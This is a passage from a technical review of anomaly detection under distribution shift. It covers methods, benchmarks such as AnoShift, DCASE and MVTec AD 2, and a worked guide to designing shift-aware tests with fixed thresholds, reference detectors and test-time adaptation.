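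Cao, Nghiem and colleagues then alter normal training images in ways that leave the object intact. They change the brightness, contrast, colour or shading, or replace the background. Comparing the teacher's features before and after shows the directions in which harmless changes move them. The method keeps the 32 strongest of the 768 possible directions as the columns of a matrix V, and removes them from every residual:

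r′ = r − VVᵀr

In a simplified example, residuals have two directions, and the first is harmless. A normal patch under a new lamp has the residual (5, 1), with length 5.1, and a scratch has (2, 4), with length 4.5, so the normal patch looks more anomalous. Setting the first number to zero changes the lengths to 1 and 4, so the scratch now looks more anomalous.

The filter also removes much of the evidence for real defects. On AeBAD-S, the 32 directions contained 42.0% of the squared length of residuals at defects and 42.1% at normal places, whereas 32 randomly chosen directions would contain 4.2%. The filter still works because it shrinks normal and defective residuals by similar proportions within an image, but removes more from images whose conditions have changed. It removed 52% from normal patches with a new background, compared with 40% under the training conditions. For locating defects,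 NFAD uses a milder filter that spares directions with mostly local effects.

Without the filter, the same detector scored 86.7% on AeBAD-S, compared with MMR's 84.6%. The filter added 4.3 points, so about a third of NFAD's lead over MMR comes from the underlying detector. The standard deviation across five training runs was 0.15 points. On MVTec AD, the filter added 0.7 points.

The artificial changes in training match two of AeBAD's three shifts, background and illumination. They don't include changes of viewpoint, the shift on which NFAD scored lowest. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues also tested corrupted images from VisA, another industrial data set, where the filter improved scores by up to 5.9 points under changed contrast and 4.5 points under noise. They count noise as a shift the method had not seen, although one of the artificial backgrounds consisted of noise. They compared design choices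 on the test data, as was done for GNL. The AUROC varied only between 89.8% and 91.4% as they changed the number of directions, and they did not pick the number that scored best, so this comparison can explain little of the gain.

### ShiftSplit-AD: separating broad changes from local ones

Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, tried a method that needs no artificial changes. A new lamp probably alters most of an image in a similar way, while a scratch affects only a few places. The method divides each test image into 256 patches and subtracts from each patch's features those of the most similar normal training patch. It stacks the residuals as the rows of a matrix R and looks for two matrices L and S that together come close to R, by minimising

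½ ‖R − L − S‖² + 10 · ‖L‖* + 8 · Σ ‖S_i‖

The second term is small if a few shared patterns can describe L, so L should absorb changes that affect many patches alike. The third term adds up the lengths of the rows of S and pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few unusual patches have nonzero rows. The anomaly score is the average length of the five largest rows of S.

On AeBAD-S, this raised AUROC from 67.80% to 72.94% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 2.4 to 8.1 points). PR-AUC rose from 80.52% to 84.65%. Chance PR-AUC is about 70% because most test images show damage. AUROC improved for three kinds of damage but fell from 88.94% to 77.96% for the kind called breakdown.

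Muhamath chose the settings using labelled test images of bottles from MVTec AD, then left them unchanged for AeBAD-S and four other MVTec categories. On bottles with added noise, the method raised AUROC from 74.21% to 98.65%. On the four other MVTec categories, it lowered average AUROC from 98.90% to 91.33% on clean images and from 98.77% to 89.31% with added noise, so testing on bottles alone would have been badly misleading.

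The assumption was wrong for the bottles. It took about 48 shared patterns to capture 90% of the residuals for noisy normal images, and about 43 for real defects. Defects had at least as much shared structure as the shift, so L also absorbed part of the defects. Muhamath concludes that the method can help where a shift strongly distorts the scores, but should not be the default.

ShiftSplit-AD's 72.94% and NFAD's 91.0% are not directly comparable. Muhamath pools all test images, so a normal blade under new light must also get a lower anomaly score than a damaged blade under the old light. NFAD's figure is the average of separate results for the four conditions. The two methods also use different pretrained networks.

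### Invariance across known environments

According to Muhamath, *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses causal reasoning to derive a training penalty that makes features partly invariant across environments, or domains. For example, a crack in a blade does not depend on the lamp above it, so the features a detector uses to find cracks should not depend on the lamp either.

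This kind of penalty compares environments during training, so it needs normal samples from at least two environments, each labelled with its environment. These labels are much easier to get than labelled defects, because factory staff often know which camera or lamp was used for an image. But AeBAD-S has only one training environment, and changes that nobody notices don't get labelled. The penalty can also remove useful information if the products differ between environments, for example because each camera inspects a different batch.

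GNL and NFAD can learn without environment labels by altering normal images to make pairs that differ only in a known way. However, they can learn from these pairs only about the kinds of change that researchers thought to include.

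## Why supervised benchmarks dominate

The table compares the main benchmarks described so far.

| Benchmark and data | Source of the shift | Training data | Source of test labels | Metric | Model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS: ten data sets | New hospitals, cameras, years or users; changed mix of groups | Labelled source samples | Annotators and existing records | Varies, e.g. macro F1 | Labelled validation data, usually from other domains |
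| DomainBed: seven image collections | Style, place, rotation, colour | Labelled images from all domains but one | Existing class labels | Accuracy | Three rules, reported side by side |
| *Mind the Gap*: news and abstracts | Later publication dates | Text without labels | The text itself | Perplexity | Same architecture for both models |
| Shi, Torr and colleagues: image features | Broken shortcuts, new hospital or region | Images, then labels for a linear classifier | Existing class labels | Accuracy | Labelled OOD validation data |
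| DCASE Task 2: machine sounds | Speed, load, noise | Normal clips, 990 source and 10 target | Deliberate damage | Harmonic mean of AUROCs | Since 2023, tuning on other types of machine |
| AnoShift: network traffic | Ten years of change | Normal sessions, 2006–2010 | Origin of the traffic, alerts | AUROC per year | Basic hyperparameters |
| Cao, Zhu and Pang: four image collections | Corruptions, styles | Normal unshifted images | Existing class and defect labels | AUROC | No validation set described |
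| MVTec AD 2: industrial images | Lighting | Normal images | Defects marked by MVTec | AU-PRO | Labelled public test part |

In the last four, detectors learn from normal samples only, but testing them still required labelled anomalies. There are at least four possible reasons why such benchmarks are rare: "normal" is ambiguous, long labelled records are scarce, supervised data is easy to reuse, and tuning requires labels.

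### What stays constant when the domain changes

Designers of supervised benchmarks know from the class names what has to stay constant across domains. For example, a photograph of a dog should still be classified as a dog when it comes from a new country. An anomaly detector has to infer what is normal from its training data, which no longer cover everything normal after a shift.

Suppose a detector trains on group A, a set of recordings of a healthy motor at one speed. The unlabelled test data contain more recordings from A and two new groups, B and C. B could come from the healthy motor at a new speed and C from a motor with a broken bearing, or the other way round. The training and test recordings are the same in either case, so the detector gives the same scores, even if it adapts to the test data.

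Let p be the probability that a detector scores a random recording from C higher than one from B, counting ties as half. The detector's AUROC for separating faults from shifted normal recordings is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. Every detector therefore averages 50% across the two worlds, and one that gets 90% in one world gets 10% in the other.

Familiar recordings in the test set can hide this problem. If half of the normal test recordings come from A and the detector ranks all of them below B and C, its overall AUROC is (1 + p)/2 in the first world and 1 − p/2 in the second. The average of the two is 75%, although the detector has no information about which new sound is the fault. Identifying the fault requires outside information, such as a few normal recordings at the new speed or an assumption that faults are rare.

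In practice, people give the same data opposite labels. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that domain generalisation treats covariate shift as a nuisance, whereas a detector of AI-generated images has to detect it. If a generator produces a picture of a cat, an animal classifier should answer "cat" and the detector should flag it.

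Labels do not remove all the ambiguity. After concept shift, old labels can mislead a classifier, as the failure of supervised models on AnoShift's last two years suggests. Even without concept shift, a group of pictures unlike any in the training data could in principle belong to any class.

The problem is usually smaller in supervised benchmarks, because designers tend to keep the labelling rule fixed and the training examples show which differences matter. For example, a classifier trained on labelled photographs of elephants, dogs and guitars can learn that shape separates the classes, which can help it classify sketches. An anomaly detector trained only on elephants lacks this evidence because it has no other classes to compare them with.

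A designer can also fix the meaning of "normal" in advance. *VID-AD* (Nakata, 2026) does this for logical anomalies, which break a rule about the scene, such as which parts it should contain. The benchmark tests detectors under five capture conditions, including changed lighting and blur, and a blurred picture that follows the rule still counts as normal. The ambiguity therefore makes these benchmarks harder to solve but not necessarily harder to build, so it cannot by itself explain why there are so few.

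### The search for long labelled records

Dragoi and colleagues examined many other data sets before choosing the Kyoto traffic for AnoShift, and they list 22 that they did not use. They wanted a time span long enough for a shift to occur naturally, and data on which existing methods did not already score nearly perfectly.

Eight of these contain network traffic and cover between 2 and 90 days, compared with ten years for the Kyoto data. Five of the eight cover less than three weeks. In two of those five, the types of attack change from day to day, so splitting by date would change the attacks as well as the normal traffic. The three longest cover 45, 58 and 90 days, but the best reported AUROC on them was already 98% or 99%.

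Dragoi and colleagues found no clear shift over time in five collections of system logs, which cover between 40 hours and 570 days, and left them for further analysis. They converted one log, BGL, into events with two different programs and ran the same detector on both versions. It scored 67% and 68% on the earliest period, 43% and 73% on the middle one, and 45% and 35% on the last. The drop by the last period could indicate a shift, but the 30-point gap in the middle period shows how much the result depends on the program used.

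The remaining nine data sets are time series from sources such as servers and water-treatment plants. The best unsupervised AUROC was at least 98% on six of them. Two of the other three cover only 11 and 16 days.

Excluding nearly solved data sets may have been too strict, because most tests use training and test data from the same period. Dragoi and colleagues name this as one reason for the high scores. XGBoost's results on AnoShift showed that a model can score high without a shift and still drop sharply under one. A better criterion would be the score after splitting the data by time, although the short time span of most of the rejected network data would still be a problem.

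Labelling is a major reason long records are rare. According to Dragoi and colleagues, large network data sets usually come either from places where almost all traffic is normal or from places where researchers treat every connection as an attack. The Kyoto honeypots are of the second kind, so their data was easy to label, but the normal traffic varied little.

Rare anomalies also increase the number of samples that must be checked. If 1% of samples are anomalous, finding 100 anomalies per domain means checking about 10,000 samples in each, or 50,000 for a benchmark with five domains. In a task with two equally common classes, about 200 samples per domain would give 100 of each class.

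However, researchers can avoid both the wait and much of the labelling by producing the changes themselves, as the DCASE organisers do with machine speeds and deliberate damage. *Exathlon*, a data set of computer-system measurements, was produced in a similar way. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025), it contains 93 runs of ten applications on a computer cluster, under different settings and input rates. The labels mark when each problem began and how long its effects lasted. Even the normal records of a single application differ between training and test data, because the conditions differed between runs.

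The shortage of long records is thus a good explanation for the lack of benchmarks with slow, natural change, but a weaker one for the lack of benchmarks with deliberate changes.

### Reusing labelled data

Supervised benchmarks can draw on many existing datasets. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, collected 29 shifted test sets, 27 for image classification and two for text. Many of these include the metadata, such as the hospital, camera or picture style, needed to split the data by domain.

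Anomaly-detection researchers have also reused labelled data on a large scale, but usually without a shift. *ADBench* (2022) compares 30 methods on 57 tabular data sets from fields such as medicine, finance and security. It randomly splits each data set into 70% training and 30% test data, with the same share of anomalies in each part. The two parts therefore don't differ systematically by year or hospital, or in how common anomalies are. One of its robustness tests repeats each anomaly up to six times, but in both the training and the test data.

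Supervised benchmarks dominate partly because people have traditionally used unsupervised detectors to score the same data they were fitted to. *ADBench* notes that developers mainly design them for this purpose. For instance, someone looking for errors in an existing table fits a detector to the whole table and inspects the rows with the highest scores. No later data are involved, so no shift can occur between training and use. *ADBench* adapted the methods to score new samples but kept the random split.

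This choice also limits what can be concluded from its main result, that none of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than all the others. Methods that perform alike on a random split may differ under a shift, much as image detectors with nearly equal scores on MVTec AD had scores far apart on AeBAD-S.

Converting a supervised shift benchmark into one for anomaly detection is technically simple and takes two steps. The first is to treat one class as normal and the rest as anomalies. *ADBench* did this for ten image and text data sets, reducing the anomalies to 5% of the samples. The second is to train on the normal class in one domain and test in another, as Cao, Zhu and Pang did with picture styles.

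The main objection to such conversions is that ordinary categories are poor substitutes for real defects. This is a reason to interpret the results carefully, but it applies equally to the converted data sets that researchers already use without a distribution shift. The habit of splitting data at random seems to explain the dominance of supervised benchmarks better than the cost of collecting new data does.

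### Tuning without labelled anomalies

Every benchmark in the opening table except the one for text needs labels from people or records to score a model. Supervised benchmarks have an advantage because their labelled source data can also be used to choose hyperparameters. An anomaly detector trained on normal samples has no labelled anomalies for comparing settings.

*ADBench* avoids the problem by using each method's default settings from its original paper. This treats all methods alike, but it can penalise those that need more tuning. Deep SVDD and another neural detector did worse than simpler methods, which *ADBench* attributes partly to their many hyperparameters and the lack of labels to set them. On MVTec AD 2, the server for the private images accepts only a few submissions, so *Reproducing INP-Former* submitted two versions of its detector and compared other settings on the public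 part.

Even a few labels can make the unsupervised setting unattractive. In *ADBench*, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best unsupervised method with only 1% of the training anomalies labelled. An organisation that has labelled enough anomalies for a good benchmark may therefore have enough to train a better detector, which could draw research towards methods that use labels. The 1% result comes from random splits, however, and may not hold when new kinds of anomaly appear.

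### Predicting performance from unlabelled data

If researchers could estimate a model's performance on unlabelled target data, they would need fewer labels. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods for this on 1,444 trained classifiers. One of them, ATC, uses the classifier's confidence in its answers. If the classifier is right on 90% of labelled source samples, ATC sets a confidence threshold that 90% of those samples exceed. If 70% of the target samples exceed it, ATC predicts 70% accuracy on the target data. Another method measures how often different models give the same answer to the same unlabelled sample.

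The score in ODP-Bench is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between a model's predicted and true rank. If a method ranks three models correctly except for swapping the last two, ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The table gives results for two of the methods and the number of methods, out of ten, with ρ above 0.7.

| Test data | Shift | ATC | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7 |
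|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruptions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW (land use, WILDS) | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife, WILDS) | Cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, WILDS) | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Share of men and women | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

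On the tumour data, the model that the agreement method ranks highest tends to be a poor one. On CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and models often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Methods that rely on confidence then predict good performance where it is bad.

The results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the methods work on artificial corruptions but often fail on natural shifts. Only two methods exceed 0.7 on TinyImageNet-C, which contains artificial corruptions, while nine do so on NICO++, which shows objects against different real backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because it involves mostly covariate shift. The kind of shift may therefore matter more than whether it is artificial. A high rank correlation also shows only that a method can rank models, not that it can predict their accuracy.

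Anomaly detectors can't use ATC in the same way, because it needs labelled source data to set its confidence threshold. Normal samples alone show how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how many anomalies it catches. Two detectors may both flag 5% of normal samples while one finds 90% of the anomalies and the other almost none. Without labelled anomalies or an assumption about what anomalies look like, no method can tell the two detectors apart.

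### Noticing small shifts

An operator without labels might at least want a warning that the data have changed. Gabetni and colleagues tested whether existing detectors could give this warning by distinguishing ordinary ImageNet photographs from shifted images of the same categories. The AUROC calculation treats the shifted images as anomalies. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC, in percent, for each group of detectors. The last column is for DisCoPatch, which learned from labelled examples of both kinds of image.

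| Shifted images | 12 anomaly detectors | 14 OOD detectors | DisCoPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2: newly collected photographs | 50.0–55.2 | 53.6–58.6 | 90.6 |
| GenImage: computer-generated pictures | 55.3–62.4 | 50.4–60.5 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, sketches and similar | 50.4–63.7 | 63.8–87.1 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-C: corrupted photographs | 59.9–85.6 | 50.1–79.7 | 77.7 |

None of the detectors trained without shifted examples did much better than chance on the new photographs. They generally did better on larger shifts, although the anomaly detectors still did poorly on paintings and sketches.

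Gabetni and colleagues attribute the difficulty of small shifts to the overlap between the two distributions. They measure the overlap with the total variation distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If both kinds of image are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is (1 − d)/2, which is 45% for d = 0.1.

DisCoPatch's results suggest that overlap is not the main obstacle on ImageNet-V2. AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so a true AUROC of 90.6% requires d to be at least 0.57, which would put the lowest possible error rate at 22% or less. The images must contain differences that the other detectors do not use, though these could be as trivial as file compression.

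Unlabelled images from the new conditions can also reveal such differences. Gabetni and colleagues propose a method that takes known ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones. Across the four collections, it averaged 98.2% when half of the mixture was shifted and 91.6% when 5% was. It did worse on shifts it had not been trained on. After training on corrupted photographs, for example, it averaged 63.6% on the other three collections.

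These results mean something different for anomaly detection, where a detector that can't distinguish new normal photographs from old ones is behaving correctly if the change is harmless. But the lack of a warning doesn't show that the detector still ranks faults reliably. Labelled tests are therefore more important when small shifts go unnoticed, although people are also less likely to see the need for them.

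### Inherent limits and the state of the field in 2026

Better algorithms alone cannot remove two of these obstacles. A detector needs outside information to decide whether an unfamiliar group is normal, and researchers need labelled anomalies, or assumptions about them, to measure how many it catches. Long records are scarce mostly because of their cost. Random splits and the lack of a standard rule for choosing settings persist largely out of custom, and researchers could change both with existing data.

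Some studies of anomaly detection already test for distribution shift. *CAShift* (2025), a benchmark for detecting attacks in the logs of cloud systems, includes three types of change in normal behaviour. It criticises most earlier data sets in its field for having a single release that ignores changes over time. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (2025) tests detectors on networks whose connections change. It alters the features of the network's members at five strengths, then inserts false connections equal to 10% of each test set. This gives precise control over the shift and the anomalies, but both are artificial.

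Industrial images have received the most attention. The 2026 VAND challenge, held at a computer-vision conference, devoted its industrial track to changes in lighting and other recording conditions. According to *SuperADD* (2026), which describes one of the entries, the track used MVTec AD 2 and also required detectors to work quickly. *SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore's AU-PRO, calculated over false-positive rates up to 30%, falls from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. It warns that the newer data also have different objects and defects, so the fall does not measure the effect of a shift alone. Comparisons within MVTec AD 2 still show substantial losses under unfamiliar lighting.

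Unsupervised benchmarks for distribution shift were nearly absent in 2022, when AnoShift appeared. Some now exist for anomaly detection in machine sounds and industrial images. Benchmarks for natural change over many years are still nearly absent, and none of the newer ones has a record comparable to AnoShift's ten years. The same gap remains for tasks such as clustering, where researchers would first have to agree on what a correct answer under shift is.

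## How to design a shift-aware test for an anomaly detector

Operators who want to know whether a detector will still work after a change usually have to build their own test, because few public benchmarks cover their machines or traffic. The definition of "normal" comes first because it determines the labels, and every score depends on the labels.

### Which changes to ignore and which to flag

The designer first writes down which changes should raise an alarm and which should not. For a factory motor, a worn bearing should trigger one at any speed, but a new speed within the motor's rated range or noise from a neighbouring machine should not. Recordings of normal operation at one speed are not enough to decide this, because an unfamiliar sound could come from a fault or a new speed. Without a written list, researchers could decide whether an alarm at a new speed counts as a success or an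 error after seeing the results.

A test designer can instead define normal behaviour by how often it occurs. The detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) finds short recurring patterns in a time series and weights each by its frequency. Its anomaly score is the weighted sum of a new stretch's distances to these patterns. This saves the work of writing a list, but a damaged bearing that clicks at every turn also produces a frequent pattern. Assuming that frequent behaviour is normal is reasonable for a detector but a poor way to label test data, because the test would then favour detectors that make the same assumption.

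Some changes don't fit either list. For example, a microphone that has slipped from its mount needs fixing but is not a machine fault. The designer can give such cases a separate class, or leave them out of the score and report how many there were. The main drawback of a written list is that it takes up experts' time. The results also apply only to the changes on the list.

The same labelling rule then has to apply in every domain. If engineers inspect every motor in summer but rely on an old detector's alarms in winter, the difference between the two scores partly reflects the labels. In *When Model Meets New Normals*, a study of time-series detectors that adapt to change, Kim, Park and Choo (2023) point out that criteria for anomalies differ between applications, which makes it hard to tell whether an unusual test sample is an anomaly or a shifted normal sample. They suggest asking people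 to label a selected part of the test data. The labellers should know the operating conditions but not the detector's scores, which could influence their judgement.

Small labelling errors may matter less than labelling rules that differ between domains. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, sorted 45 experimental settings by whether adaptation improved a time-series detector. Lengthening every labelled anomaly by 10% changed none of the 45 results, shortening them by 10% changed at most four, and marking 10% of anomalies as normal changed at most six. They applied these errors throughout the data, whereas a rule that differed between domains would distort only one side of the comparison.

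### An in-distribution test and several degrees of shift

The ID test recordings should come from different days than the training data. Otherwise, ordinary day-to-day variation would appear only in the target test and look like an effect of the new speed.

In some applications, the familiar samples need testing again after the shift. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* studies graphs, such as networks of users, where a detector computes each member's features partly from its neighbours. Unseen normal members caused false alarms and distorted the features of familiar normal members.

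Most benchmarks use one fixed degree of shift for each data set. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* reports that neural networks can be robust to some degrees of shift and not to others, and that CLIP can be sensitive to even tiny shifts in a new task. A motor test could therefore use speeds 5%, 15% and 30% above the training range and report each result separately, because a single average would not show where the detector fails. If it fails only at 30%, the operator can restrict its use to lower speeds.

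It is useful to grade a shift in physical units, such as speed, because statistical distances can disagree about which shifts are large. Among the 15 data sets in *When Normality Shifts*, the digit data set optdigits has the smallest shift by Jeffreys divergence (0.19) but the largest by optimal-transport distance (0.55). A data set of satellite measurements has the smallest optimal-transport distance (0.01) but a Jeffreys divergence of 3.23. Neither measure necessarily predicts how difficult a shift is for a detector. The wine data have by far the largest Jeffreys divergence (15.43), yet the study's detector reached an AUROC of 99.9% on them without adapting.

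In practice, several factors also change at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues found that most image data sets for testing OOD generalisation cover only one kind of shift, and they recommend varying several attributes within one data set. Testing every combination can require many anomalies. Four speeds and three noise levels make 12 conditions, so 100 anomalies per condition means 1,200 in total. Varying one factor at a time and adding the most extreme combination reduces this to seven conditions, but can miss a failure that occurs only at a moderate combination.

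### A reference detector trained on target normals

As in WILDS, a lower target score may come from a harder test set instead of the shift. A fault may be quieter at high speed, for example. To separate the two causes, the designer trains a reference detector on normal samples from the target domain and tests it on the same target data. If S_ID and S_OOD are the source-trained detector's scores on the source and target tests, and S_ref is the reference detector's score on the target test, then

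S_ID − S_OOD = (S_ID − S_ref) + (S_ref − S_OOD)

The first bracket estimates the difference in difficulty, and the second estimates the loss from the shift. If S_ID is 95%, S_OOD is 75% and S_ref is 80%, the total drop is 20 points, but familiarity with the target domain would recover only five of them. A better microphone would then help more than better handling of the shift.

Both detectors should have the same architecture and number of training samples, and the reference detector must not be trained on the recordings used in the test. The additional work is moderate because the reference detector needs only normal samples, which are much easier to collect than faulty ones.

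The reference score is not an upper limit, because more normal data from the new domain does not always help. In the closest large test of this, Mao and colleagues compared a frozen copy of an autoencoder trained on source data with a copy that kept training during the test, only on samples that the benchmark labelled as normal. They used nine collections of time series, four optimiser settings and five random seeds, which gave 180 comparisons. Continued training raised PR-AUC by more than half a point in 90 of them. The average effect ranged from a gain of 44.7 points on the GECCO data to a loss of 8.8 points on the Daphnet data.

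If a reference does no better than the source-trained detector, the shift may have been harmless, or the reference may have been unable to use the new data well. A second reference, trained on source and target samples together, helps to check which is true. Mao and colleagues updated existing detectors instead of training new ones, so a reference trained from scratch might do better than theirs did.

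### Data permitted in training

The designer then decides how much target-domain data a detector may use before the test. The options include no data, a small set such as the ten normal clips in DCASE, and a large unlabelled collection. Results obtained under different options need separate rankings.

The test should also give the detector the same domain labels it would have in real use. Withholding the motor's speed makes the test harder than real use if the control system always reports it, and providing a noise label makes the test too easy if background noise normally changes without anyone noticing. The designer should record separately which labels are available during training and which are available when the detector is in use.

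The third question is whether the supposedly normal training data may contain anomalies. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* notes that real data often contain undetected or mislabelled anomalies, which can make detectors much worse. A designer can train each detector once on carefully checked data and again with, say, 1% and 5% anomalies mixed in. This triples the number of training runs, and the anomalies used in training can't be used in the test. Contamination matters particularly for small target samples, because a single faulty recording in a sample of ten is 10% contamination.

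### Tuning without anomalies

A designer can use a detector's default settings, tune it on other machines, or tune it on artificial anomalies. Default settings take little effort but put methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. Settings tuned on fans may not suit pumps. Artificial anomalies favour detectors that respond to the same artificial features. The designer can also set aside some real anomalies for tuning and report the result in a separate category. These anomalies should be of different kinds from those in the test, or the detector will be tuned to faults that are supposed to be unknown.

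The alarm threshold is also a setting, and researchers often choose it using the test data. Kim, Park and Choo criticise earlier studies for choosing whichever threshold gave the best test result. In their comparison, a detector called USAD reached an F1 of 26.0% on WADI, a water-system dataset, with a threshold of 585.845, although no training sample had scored above 0.225. An operator with only training data would have had no reason to choose a threshold about 2,600 times the highest training score.

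*When Normality Shifts* uses a milder form of test information. For its F1 scores, it flags the highest-scoring samples up to the known share of anomalies. If there are ten anomalies, the detector raises about ten alarms, however much the shift has raised the scores. This still measures ranking, but it can't reveal a large increase in false alarms. A threshold fixed on normal samples held back from the source data avoids both problems and needs no extra data.

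### Data sets, seeds and the worst domain

Repeated training runs cannot replace additional data sets. In half of the 180 settings that Mao and colleagues tested, neither labelled normal samples nor ordinary adaptation brought a clear gain. But many of these settings differed only in the optimiser or random seed. When they resampled whole data sets, the 95% interval for that share ran from 19% to 81%. Training with five seeds on one motor would show how much the result varies between runs, but not whether it holds for another motor.

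The collection should include some domains with little shift, since adaptation can make a detector worse where nothing has changed. Kim, Park and Choo included a set of credit-card transactions for this reason, and their method left AUROC on it at 94.3%. The main experiments in *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026), another method for adapting time-series detectors, use five servers chosen for their prominent shifts. As in WILDS, selecting for large shifts helps to compare methods, but it probably overstates what an ordinary operator would gain from adaptation.

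The designer should also report the score on the worst domain, because an average can hide a motor on which the detector fails. This worst score is biased downward when each domain has few anomalies. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 90% in each of five domains, and each domain has 100 independent faults. Each score then has a standard error of three percentage points, and the lowest of the five will average about 86.5%. The bias grows with the number of domains, so the worst score needs a confidence interval and ideally a second test on new data from that domain.

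### Alarm rates at a fixed threshold

A detector can keep ranking samples perfectly and still become unusable. Suppose that scores in the source domain follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for normal samples and 3.608 for anomalies. A threshold of 2.326 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 90% of anomalies. An operator sees 10,000 events a day, ten of which are anomalies. A shift adds 0.92 to every score in the target domain. The last column shows a shift that subtracts 0.92 instead.

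| Quantity | Source | Target, scores 0.92 higher | Target, scores 0.92 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Detection rate | 90.0% | 98.6% | 64.1% |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 797 | 6 |
| Anomalies found per day | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1.2% | 52% |
| AUROC within the domain | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The shift does not change AUROC within each domain, which stays at Φ(3.608/√2), or 99.5%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pooling equal numbers of samples from the source and the higher-scoring target barely reveals the shift, because AUROC falls only to 99.0% even though the target's false alarms have increased eightfold. Precision alone would also mislead, because it rises to 52% in the last column, where the detector misses more than a third of the anomalies.

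The same effect appears in real data. Kim, Mok and colleagues tested their method on one server with three thresholds, set so that 0.5%, 1% and 5% of normal validation samples exceeded them. AUROC was about 92% each time, but F1 was 10.7%, 68.8% and 72.5% respectively.

Raising the threshold by 0.92 would restore the original alarm rates, but the operator has to estimate this correction from target data. A simple rule is to use the highest score among n normal target samples as the new threshold, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1). Ten samples give 9%, which is no improvement on 8%, and reaching 1% takes 99 samples. If the operator knows that the shift moves all scores equally, ten samples can give a more accurate threshold, because their mean estimates the shift with a standard error of 0.32. The false-alarm rate would then be between 0.4% and 2.2% about two times in three.

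Undetected anomalies in the calibration data cause the opposite error. If 1% of the supposedly normal source samples are anomalies, a threshold set to flag the top 1% of scores rises from 2.33 to about 2.84. The detector then finds only 78% of anomalies instead of 90%.

A useful report therefore gives these figures for every domain:

- the false-alarm and detection rates at a threshold fixed before the test, with confidence intervals
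- the number of alarms per day and the precision at a stated prevalence
- AUROC within the domain, and AUROC between its normal samples and the anomalies of all domains
- the same figures for the reference detector.

If the false-alarm rate rises while AUROC within the domain stays high, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC falls below the reference value, the detector itself needs to change.

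A common version of F1 for time series counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. On WADI, the Anomaly Transformer detector scored 91.5% by this measure, but its AUROC was 50.1%. Kim, Park and Choo explain that it raises alarms at regular intervals, so it is likely to hit any long anomaly by chance. Reporting how many alarms occur outside the anomalous periods would reveal this problem.

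### Test-time adaptation with one sample or a batch

A detector that adapts during the test needs additional rules, which depend on how many test samples it is given at once. With one sample at a time, it can adjust for general features, such as an image's brightness, but it cannot compare samples to check whether others have changed in the same way. GNL, which moves each test image's style towards that of a training image, works this way. Each sample's score is independent of the rest of the test set, so changing the number of anomalies or the order of the samples does not affect that score.

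A detector that scores samples in batches can correct a shift that affects most of them. In the example above, it could subtract the batch's average score before applying the threshold. With ten anomalies among 10,000 events, this removes almost exactly 0.92 and restores the original alarm rates. But anomalies also raise the average, so if they make up 20% of the batch, the correction is too large by 0.72 and the detection rate falls to 71%. At 50%, it falls to 30%. AUROC within the batch would again stay at 99.5%.

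A test of a detector that adapts to each batch should include batches with different shares of anomalies, from zero to well above the expected share. Anomalies often occur close together, so a real attack or fault can fill a whole batch. The designer should also fix the batch size and state whether the samples arrive in their original order. Shuffling a day's events spreads a short attack over many batches, which makes adaptation look safer than it is.

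*When Normality Shifts* uses the whole unlabelled test set as one batch. Its method, RTTAD, first labels the samples that seem most clearly normal or anomalous. It then trains the model to reconstruct these normal samples well and the anomalous ones badly, and to move the features of the normal ones closer to those of known normal samples. It repeats these steps for several rounds before scoring the same test set. This suits a monthly check of a stored table, but it would not suit an alarm system because later samples influence the scores of earlier ones.

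In the study's comparison of different versions, adapting the detector without either one of two safeguards was much worse than not adapting it. Average AUROC over the 15 data sets was 78.3% without adaptation and 84.1% with the full method. It fell to 64.3% when the method no longer moved features towards known normal samples, and to 65.9% when it adapted to the test samples without keeping what it had learned about earlier normal patterns.

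RTTAD sometimes improved detection even when most of its anomaly labels were wrong. On pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, only 7% of the samples it labelled as anomalies in the first round were anomalies, and none were in the next three rounds. AUROC still rose from 41.4% to 73.1%. The labels for normal samples were almost always right, which may explain the gain, but a method that penalises supposed anomalies could seriously harm detection if those samples were shifted normal ones.

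### Test-time adaptation on a stream

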